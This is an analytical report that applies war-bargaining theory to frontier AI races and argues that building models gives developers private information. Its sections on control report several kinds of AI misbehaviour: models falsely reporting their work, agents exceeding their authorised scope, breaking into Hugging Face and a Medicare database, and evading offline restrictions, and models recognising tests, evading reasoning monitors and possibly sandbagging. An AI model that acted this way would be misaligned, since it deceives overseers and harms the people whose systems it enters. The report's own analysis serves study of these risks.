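# How building frontier AI turns shared uncertainty into the leader's private information

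## The claim, and the bargaining ideas it rests on

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies compete to build them, and governments that see military or economic power in the technology compete as well. Before a company trains a new frontier system, nobody, including the company, knows how capable it will be or how well people will be able to control it. The company and its competitors have only forecasts. By training and testing the system, the company learns part of the answer before anyone else.

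The claim is that once one competitor builds a frontier AI system, a deal that all of them would have signed earlier may become impossible. Before then, they all share the same uncertainty and could negotiate limits on their competition on that basis. The competitor that builds the system learns something about its own prospects that the others don't know.

Two terms make the claim more exact. *Shared uncertainty* is a state in which no party knows the answer and all have the same evidence about it. *Private information* is evidence that one party has, that the others lack, and that bears on what each would get without an agreement. The claim is that building frontier AI turns shared uncertainty into private information, to the cost of possible agreements. It needs four premises:

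1. Building answers questions that argument cannot. Some facts about what a system can do, and whether it stays under control, come to light only when somebody trains it and runs it.
2. The builder learns first.
3. Rivals see only part of what the builder sees.
4. This difference in knowledge can block agreements that equal ignorance allowed.

The bargainers may be companies or states. In this report, the leader is the developer that runs an experiment first, or the state behind it, and a rival is any competitor that has not run it. Treating a company's lead as its state's needs some defence, since mostly companies build these systems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give three reasons for doing so in the American case. The government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, it may draw closer to them, and foreign governments may believe in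 close ties where few exist. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

The parties might bargain over the pace of development, a common limit on it (such as a cap on the computing power used for any one system), or shares of the benefit, such as revenue or access to the finished technology. A *settlement* is an agreement of this kind that replaces the race. The *race* is what happens without a settlement: each side keeps building, at a cost, and one may win the advantage.

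### Why a costly race leaves room for a settlement

Political scientists developed the relevant theory to explain war. The modern approach treats war as a failure of bargaining, according to the University of California's institute on global conflict (IGCC, 2025). Fighting is expensive, so why don't countries simply agree on the outcome it would likely produce? *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned that question into a small model.

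Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide. A's share is *x*, anywhere between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A, on average, and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. So A prefers peace at any *x* above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace at any *x* below *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer every division between those two points to war. This set is the *bargaining range*, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total loss the two sides avoid by not fighting.

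The model carries over to an AI race with little change. A is the leader, *p* is its chance of winning whatever advantage the technology gives, and *a* and *b* are the costs of racing, such as duplicated data centres, tests cut short, and money spent only to gain position. As long as racing costs something, some division of the prize leaves both sides better off than racing would.

The size of the bargaining range depends on the stakes, because the model measures costs relative to the value of the prize. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from defeating each other have large cost terms even if neither expects much damage. The reverse case is the worrying one for AI. If a party expects the winner to dominate the world economy, its cost term will be small even for a ruinously expensive race, and the bargaining range will be very narrow, though it will not disappear.

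The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that one side would win, and the parties know this even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side prefers to gamble, so each would take half the prize for certain at least as readily as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely, if necessary through side payments, links to other issues or a lottery. Fearon considers none of these assumptions particularly strong for disputes over territory, but all three are harder to satisfy when the dispute is over a technology that nobody has built.

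### How rational parties still fail to agree

If a bargaining range almost always exists, then wars between rational states need explaining, and Fearon thinks that only two explanations really work. (He allows a third, that some prizes truly cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing.)

One explanation of war starts from private information. States misjudge each other's strength or determination, and each then asks for more than the other will give. Fearon's contribution was to point out that this explanation is incomplete, because both sides would gain by comparing what they know and avoiding the war. They don't do this because each also wants a larger share, and even a weak state will claim to be strong if that gets it more.

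He makes the point with a variant of the model in which B, whose strength A does not know, can announce anything without penalty before A makes its demand. If some statement led A to soften its demand, every kind of B, strong or weak, would make that statement, and A would learn nothing from it. So A ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. An AI developer that tells its competitors about a formidable model it has not released is in B's position, because a developer with a disappointing model could send the same message.

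Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had much the better intelligence service and knew how far its own untested army had improved. Telling the Russians would not have helped. They would have had no reason to believe a bare statement about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing statement would have spoiled the plan of attack by revealing it. Disclosure poses a similar problem in AI, where a demonstration good enough to persuade a competitor may also teach it something.

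A party can get round the problem with a *costly signal*, an act that conveys information because a party with different information would not find it worth doing. Mobilising troops is the standard example. But such acts are often dangerous in themselves, and Fearon argues that they can raise the risk of war as well as lower it.

The other explanation needs no secrets at all. States may agree on everything, including a settlement that both prefer to war, and still be unable to trust each other to keep it. Let A's chance of victory be *p*₁ today and *p*₂, which is higher, from tomorrow on. A would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise, and tomorrow it will demand as much as B can bear. B therefore fights today if

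δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to each period relative to the one before. For patient states δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side close to nothing, so a fairly small expected shift in power is enough. B need not fear that A will attack it later. It fears the peace it would have to accept.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to AI and concludes that the commitment problem is more serious. It argues that if only one country developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), that country would more likely than not gain such a decisive advantage that no one could enforce its earlier promises. This probability is a judgement and doesn't come from a model. Patell and Guest are more doubtful that such an advantage is possible. They add that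 doubt is useful, because a foreign government needs less reassurance to decide against a preventive war if it is unsure whether the advantage can exist, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether the United States would abuse it.

The two explanations are easy to confuse in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists them as separate risk factors, although it mainly covers conflict among AI agents rather than among the people who build them. The claim about building and private information concerns only what the parties know. If an AI treaty collapses because nobody can enforce it, while all the signatories know the same things, the collapse is not evidence for or against the claim.

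### When shared uncertainty blocks an agreement, and when it does not

In the standard bargaining model, the ignorance that everyone shares before anyone builds frontier AI does not prevent agreement. The claim is therefore that building it adds secrecy as an obstacle, not that secrecy replaces ignorance as the obstacle.

Suppose nobody knows *p*. The next system may prove decisive, which would make the leader's chances high, or it may disappoint. Suppose also that both sides have a *common prior*, the same starting probabilities for all these possibilities before either gets private evidence. Then both calculate the same average chance, *m*, and the bargaining range runs from *m* − *a* to *m* + *b*, as wide as before. The spread of possibilities around the average doesn't matter, because a race that a party either wins or loses is already a gamble, and uncertainty about the odds is just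 part of that gamble. A company with no idea whether its next system will be brilliant or useless can sign the same agreement as one that is sure of a middling result, as long as the average chance is the same.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) presents a model close to the claim itself. One state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another, which may first pay to learn its own strength through a secret exercise or a weapons test. The state making the offer sees neither whether there was a test nor its result. If testing is very expensive, nobody tests, both states have the same information, and there is no war. If testing is cheap, the second state always tests, and it fights whenever it turns out to be too strong to accept the offer. War is most likely when testing is moderately expensive, because the first state then can't tell whether the second knows its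 own strength and may make the wrong offer.

Gibilisco and colleagues' more unsettling result concerns incentives. The natural offer to an ignorant opponent is one that makes it just willing to accept, given the average outcome it expects from refusing. But a little more information is worth most to a party on the edge between accepting and refusing, so this offer gives the opponent its strongest reason to learn more. The model fits AI imperfectly. Learning in the model changes only what a state knows, and the paper distinguishes this from earlier models of states that arm in secret. A company that trains a frontier system learns its strength and adds to it at the same time.

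Shared uncertainty is therefore an obstacle in its own right only if the model includes something more, such as parties that start from different probabilities. If A expects to win with probability *p* and B expects to win with probability *r*, A will not take less than *p* − *a*, and B will not concede more than 1 − *r* + *b*. A bargaining range remains only if *p* + *r* − 1, their combined overconfidence, is smaller than *a* + *b*, the total cost of the race. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models a war between two nations that hold different priors of this sort about who would eventually win. *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (Smith and Stam, 2006), a later defence of the model, treats the divergence as a fundamental potential cause of war.

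Many theorists resist this. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same beliefs. In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) ask where different priors could come from if not from different education, culture or experience, all of which are information. They think that saying nations fight because their priors differ is hardly better than saying they fight because they like to. They also show how much disagreement a common prior permits. In one example, two countries both know how a new weapon performed in someone else's war, but one puts the chance that country A would beat country B at a half and the other at a third, because they have different background knowledge. When both learn one further fact, the first estimate rises to certainty and the second only to a half, so the same news widens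 their disagreement.

This dispute matters for the claim. Suppose two AI developers draw opposite conclusions from the same published test results. If Fey and Ramsay are right, the likely reason is that each has evidence from its own laboratories. In that case the developers never shared the same uncertainty, and private information existed before anybody built the system in question. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) answers Fey and Ramsay's attack on the idea that mutual optimism causes wars, but its defence relies on costly signals and on the risk of refusal that a bargainer takes by asking for more. Both mechanisms also depend on private information. Different priors can be defended on a weaker assumption. Fearon grants that analysts with identical information may reach different conclusions because the question is too complex for them,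 though he declines to call that fully rational. How capable an unbuilt AI system will be looks like such a question, and the negotiators will be people with the same limits as those analysts.

Aversion to unknown odds is another candidate. Someone may accept a gamble at known odds but refuse one whose odds nobody can state, and for such a person uncertainty about *p* itself changes the value of the race. But this seems to count against the claim. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) measured uncertainty about the outcomes of conflict and found that states facing more of it were more cautious and fought less. *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), a summary of the article in Chicago Policy Review, ties the finding to aversion to ambiguous odds. If unknown odds make the race look worse, they widen the bargaining range. They narrow it only where the settlement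 is the more uncertain option, for instance a limit on development with untried inspections, where nobody can estimate how much each side would lose.

A taste for risk is a bigger obstacle to settlement than a dislike of ambiguity. Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, notes that a strong enough taste for risk removes the bargaining range even when the parties have complete information. When they are unsure of each other, even a slight increase in that taste makes war more likely. A founder who prefers a one-in-three chance of owning the future to a guaranteed third of it is hard to settle with, however much the parties know.

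Some outcomes are also too unfamiliar to write into a contract. Fearon's model assumes that both sides can place every possible result on a line from 0 to 1. Negotiators who want to forbid "dangerous capabilities" in a system without precedent may have no such line. They need a definition and a test, and perhaps nobody can write the test until a system of that kind exists. Talks could stall for this reason even if the parties agree about every probability. Fearon suggests side payments and lotteries for prizes that are hard to divide, but these help only if the parties can put a value on what they are dividing. Building the system may provide the missing definitions, but the leader would have them first, and a rival has reason to distrust a test that the leader wrote.

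Finally, the parties may prefer to wait for news. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), a study of how states learn while they fight and bargain, links the timing of a settlement to the speed at which information arrives, and its terms to the military position when it is reached. That is why armies often scramble for ground just before an armistice. Waiting is harder to justify, however, if the parties share a common prior. Today's estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, so neither can expect a better share, on average, by delaying, and the race uses up both sides' resources in the meantime. Waiting does make sense if the news would change what they ought to agree on. For example, a permanent ceiling on development may prove needless and be hard to lift. It also makes sense to parties with different priors, each of which expects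 the news to favour its own side. But much of the news about AI comes from building it, so if the parties wait until they know more, one of them will know more than the others.

The effect of building on the chance of a settlement depends on the parties' situation beforehand. If they had a common prior and no other difficulty, private information creates a new obstacle. The claim is strongest in this case, and so is the argument for signing early. If different priors already kept them apart, a result that both sides could see might bring them closer to agreement, but one that only one side sees may not. Private learning can even make a settlement more likely. Gibilisco and colleagues find that when uncertainty is large compared with the cost of war, the best offer to an informed opponent is a stingy one. An opponent that does not know its own strength will refuse that offer and fight, but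 one that has secretly tested itself and found that it is weaker than it had thought will accept.

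## What a developer learns by building, and when it learns first

According to the first two premises, a developer that builds a frontier system learns the answers to questions that argument cannot settle, and learns them before anyone else. How true this is depends on the question. A company that has trained a new model wants to know what it can do, how much it will speed up further research, what it costs to run, and whether people can control it. In the cases that became public in 2026, developers were the first to know what their models could do. They did worse at finding out whether they could control them, and one developer traced a break-in to its own systems only after the victim had announced it.

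### What the model can do

Before a model is finished, its developer can use smaller training runs to forecast roughly how well it will predict text it has not seen. Developers track this measure, called log-perplexity, during training, and OpenAI has published some of its figures. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its log-perplexity. To find out whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems, for example, somebody has to build it and test it.

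In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had both its model GPT-6 Astra and a set of test results, but apparently didn't know for weeks whether the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. A model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways, one of which is being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems with no human help. On 7 August the company announced that its internal tests could not rule out critical capabilities, and it paused some work on the model, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

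Public tests were little help by then. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a standard test of turning known flaws into working attacks, which can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Published test questions may also have been in models' training data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI therefore built a private test from recently disclosed flaws, and that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. A competitor could not have repeated the exercise because it had neither the test nor the model.

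For a commercial product, such a secret lasts until release. Seetharaman reported on 1 September that internal tests had shown Astra to be significantly more capable than OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and customers could start to judge its abilities themselves. The American government sometimes learns about a model's abilities before customers do. In June the White House previewed those of GPT-5.6 before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

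If a company never sells a model, no release date ends the secrecy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, called it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The word "broadly" left room for a stronger model that had not been released. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the company disclosed on 8 September that it had such a model, which had written a proof of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, OpenAI shared 722 manuscripts from the same model and warned that the results without a computer-checkable proof could contain errors.

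Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and so learn something solid about the model. But a finished manuscript doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost, or how good the model is at anything else.

In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, for longer tasks done with little supervision, and for generating data. The company called the model a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The gain was smaller than the one between two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos, so an unreleased model is not necessarily a large advance. Anthropic also told Axios that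 it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. If other developers do the same, a company that studies its rivals' public models sees only some of the models they have.

Axios made a broader claim on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, both companies have unreleased models that are significantly more capable than anything the public can use. Yeni Şafak adds that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous open problem. The report is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because the sources are unnamed and "significantly" is not a measurement. It is better evidence that a gap exists, because it is consistent with what both companies had already said on the record and neither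 disputes it in its quoted reply. OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, a week earlier. If the sources were also comparing the unreleased models with Astra, the gap remained even after that release.

### How much the model speeds up research

Whether a model speeds up its developer's research may be the most important question for a race, because the developer can use such a model to extend its lead. It is also the question for which outsiders rely most on what the developer tells them.

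In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own models, which rated the company's internal work. Outsiders can examine that work only if Anthropic gives them access, as it did with the evaluation group METR. Claude's share probably rose steeply even if the ratings contain a good deal of error, but the 26% figure might be inaccurate, particularly if the models overrated work by other versions of themselves.

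OpenAI relies more on set tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, is its first "externally released" model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, a wording that leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier. The commentator thezvi describes the five tests behind the rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and must find out what went wrong. In another, it writes a small program that must beat a reference version on an OpenAI chip. Rivals can't run either test as OpenAI does, because they don't have the logs or the chip. Outsiders could more easily imitate the remaining tests, such as cutting the time it takes to train a small language model, but only once they can use Astra.

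Thezvi doubts that the five tests give a good picture by themselves and would combine them with people's general impression from using the model at work. That impression may be the best evidence available, but it is very hard to share with outsiders. An engineer who has watched a model do a week's work in an afternoon knows something that test scores don't show, but a competitor has no reason to take the engineer's word for it.

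A company can keep the answer private almost indefinitely, since it can do research with a model without releasing it. Axios' *We've been warned* (April 2026) described AI companies as becoming less transparent while their models grew more powerful, with no federal transparency requirement. The index and the self-improvement rating became public because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish them.

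### What the model costs to run

A developer can measure how much computing power a model needs as soon as it uses the model, while outsiders see a price. GPT-6 Astra went on sale at $10 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $50 per million of output, and OpenAI's safety monitoring added 20% to the computing power the model needed, according to The Next Web (2026).

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a piece of work. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, but OpenAI claims that it scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If OpenAI calculated both costs at list prices, the new model must have used well under half as many tokens on the test. Customers can check a claim like that soon after release.

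Outsiders can't check what OpenAI pays to produce a token, because the price may include a large profit or be below cost. OpenAI can keep that figure private for as long as the product is on sale, and an unreleased model doesn't even have a price. The figure matters to a rival because a developer can use thousands of copies of a cheap model for its own research, while a very expensive one may be useful for little beyond winning prizes.

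### Whether people can control the model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes one improvement, which was that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

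This is good evidence for the first premise. Nobody was better placed than OpenAI to predict how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave, and OpenAI presumably expected the model to pass, since it had scheduled a launch. It found out otherwise by running the model, and it still had to investigate what had caused the setback, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. The public learned less. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports Jain's statement that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them.

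The second premise is weaker when a system misbehaves outside the tests meant to catch it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August. For four days, the intrusion was public but OpenAI did not know that it was responsible. Researchers later discovered that the agents had set up their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

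In June, another experimental OpenAI model gained access to a database in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company knew about the access for between ten days and six weeks before the government did.

Only the later delay is a clear case of private information. OpenAI may well have had the evidence in its logs from June onwards, but logs that nobody has read can't change what a company asks for in a negotiation. Having such logs does give a company a different advantage, because it can read them and its rivals can't.

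Builders sometimes find out faster. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions meant to keep it offline. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later and reported the incident on 25 September. OpenAI may have become better at monitoring its systems after July, or this incident may have been easier to spot. According to Rai, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past actions at the end of September and expected it might find more incidents.

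Developers don't run every test of their models, and whoever runs a test is in a position to see the result first. According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked into another organisation's system, and it blamed a mistake by an independent company that was testing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

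### How a builder can misread its own tests

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the company's most aligned, meaning the one that best follows its users' intentions. Later in September, the AI Security Institute's simulations produced the opposite ranking. Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

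Both results may be correct. The tasks were different, and the institute tested a pre-release version with some of OpenAI's protections switched off. Astra is also the stronger model, so it may finish more of the attacks it starts. But a developer that had only its own test would have thought this problem was close to solved.

Some errors are more mundane. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Other errors may be much harder to correct, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Advanced models increasingly show signs of recognising tests, and OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

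On biological threats, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Two outside groups got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model realised it was being evaluated and held back, though the groups may also have measured different skills. Either way, even with full access, OpenAI could not clearly tell whether the model had become more dangerous.

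The Axios report of 24 November is consistent with this. Its sources said that some internal models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and Business Today adds that researchers have found no reliable technical way to control the unreleased models in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the employees who gave the warnings are unnamed. Still, OpenAI's published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra make this part of the Axios report easier to believe. If it is right, building a model teaches its developer much less about how to control it than about what it can do.

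Competition can also stop a developer from learning as much as it could. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two companies that are deciding whether to launch a technology that may or may not work. They start from a common prior. Each can pay for research, and neither sees what the other finds or does. Research may produce a breakthrough, which proves that the technology works, or a breakdown, which proves that it does not. Bai assumes that breakdowns, if the technology is bad, arrive faster than breakthroughs do if it is good. A company that has found nothing therefore grows more hopeful, and its belief *q* that the technology works rises at the rate

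d*q*/d*t* = (*μ* − *λ*)*q*(1 − *q*),

where *μ* is the arrival rate of breakdowns and *λ* that of breakthroughs. Suppose the difference between the rates is 0.2 a month. A company that starts at even odds and hears nothing for six months will then put the chance of success at about 77%, without having made any discovery.

A company with no competitor would research until it was confident enough to launch or give up. With a competitor, waiting also risks letting the other company launch first. Companies that start out fairly pessimistic do some research and then launch at a random moment. If they start out more optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they do no research and immediately launch or drop out at random. This equilibrium exists even when research is free.

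The AI developers of 2026 did not behave quite like this. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and acted on the result at some commercial cost, and Anthropic delayed the training of a recent model to strengthen its security, Business Today reports. The companies in Bai's model also learn without growing stronger, as do the states in Gibilisco and colleagues' model. Still, as in Bai's model, the race that gives a developer private information also gives it a real reason to stop testing early.

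What building does to the parties' knowledge can be put in one line. Let *p* again be the leader's chance of winning the race and *s* the results of its tests. Before anybody builds, all parties are equally uncertain about *p*. If the leader starts from the common prior and updates correctly, that uncertainty divides into two parts:

Var(*p*) = Var(E[*p* | *s*]) + E[Var(*p* | *s*)].

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The first term on the right measures how far the test results are likely to move the leader's estimate, which is the part that becomes private information. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains after the leader has seen the results, which the leader still has in common with everyone else. It ranges from zero for a perfect test to all of the original uncertainty for a useless one.

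The tests of 2026 were only partly informative. A builder usually gets a better signal than its rivals, but an imperfect one, so it has some private information and still shares the remaining uncertainty with them. Its private information is probably substantial about capability and the speed of research. It has less about control, and a developer that trusts a misleading test may be more confident than its rivals without being better informed.

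## What rivals can infer from outside

The third premise is that rivals see only part of what the builder sees. They can still learn a good deal by buying access to a released model, tracking the leader's chip purchases, hiring its former staff, and sometimes reading a document accidentally left unprotected. But much of this becomes possible only once a model is on sale, and earlier evidence tends to show that the leader has something without showing how good it is.

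Learning that something is possible affects a negotiation differently from learning how to do it. If a rival learns that the leader has a powerful system, it raises its estimate of *p*, the leader's chance of winning the race, and should be willing to concede more. Learning how to build such a system lets the rival start to catch up, which lowers *p* itself.

Knowing that something works can make it much easier to find out how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others that the effort is worthwhile. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning"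 model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. In both cases, however, the imitators started from a public release, and rivals don't have that reason to try when a developer keeps a breakthrough secret.

### Released models and their test scores

Once a model is on sale, a rival can run its own tests on it and roughly guess its size from how fast it answers. The computing power used to train it is harder to find out. Epoch AI estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

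Kimi K2.5 is an *open-weight* model, meaning its developer has published the trained model for others to run and study. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

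That standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The four-month figure is good evidence that a lead in released models doesn't last long. It is much weaker evidence of how far ahead the leaders really are, because it measures the distance to models that outsiders can test. If the leader always finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the leader's public models is seven months behind what the leader has in-house. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that leading developers do not always release their most capable models.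 Epoch's data include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician but mark it as unreleased and give it no score. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's internal Model 2 outperforms the company's top public model. It would be missing from any comparison limited to models that outsiders can test.

Public test scores also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although some of that difference may come from outside services that run the open models badly. The lag also varies by skill. It was about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

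Leaders can misjudge followers for the same reason, since followers can also have private information. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Moonshot presumably knew how good its model was before Washington did. Success at one kind of coding doesn't mean China has reached parity, and the average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14, is still the better guide to the usual distance between the two countries' models, although Epoch AI calculated it before Kimi K3 appeared.

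The developer's own account of its tests may come out even later than the model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) found that developers often shared information about capabilities only at release. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the report on its risks almost three months later.

### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The White House said in April 2026 that China was doing it on an "industrial scale", and Beijing called such accusations baseless, according to DW.

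Distillation works, whether or not the accusations are true. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The copies are worse than the original, especially when they are small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a company come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not with ten times less.

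The rival still has to learn a good deal for itself. Strong reasoning models usually need large-scale training by trial and error, which training on another model's answers can't fully replace. The rival also can't distil a model it can't query.

Distillation therefore gives the leader a reason for secrecy. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that China locks in gains with each generation of American models its developers distil, just as AI may be about to accelerate AI research. A leader that accepts this argument might sell its second-best model and keep the best for itself or a few chosen customers. Rivals would then have less to copy and would know less about the leader's strength.

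### Chips, data centres and staff

A data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide, so rivals can tell how much computing power the leader will have, often well before the centre produces a model. But they can't tell from the building how the leader uses that power. Most of the computing power that AI companies pay for goes to experiments, and less goes to a model's final training run.

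Even the size of a training run is a poor guide to the result. By Epoch's admittedly speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. Counting chip purchases also misses computing power that a company rents through the cloud or gets from smugglers, and Epoch expects that both could help Chinese developers. A rival that watches the leader's construction sites learns roughly what the leader has the resources to try, but not what worked.

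Someone who has worked for the leader may know both what worked and how it was done. Researchers gossip and change employers, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. They are probably the best legal source on methods, and one of the few that can provide information about an unreleased model. The main weakness is that former employees know only about work done before they left.

The movement of researchers also favours the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Knowledge presumably spreads more easily between companies in San Francisco than from San Francisco to Beijing. American companies may therefore find it easier to agree on how strong the leader is than the American and Chinese governments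 would.

### What the Mythos leak revealed

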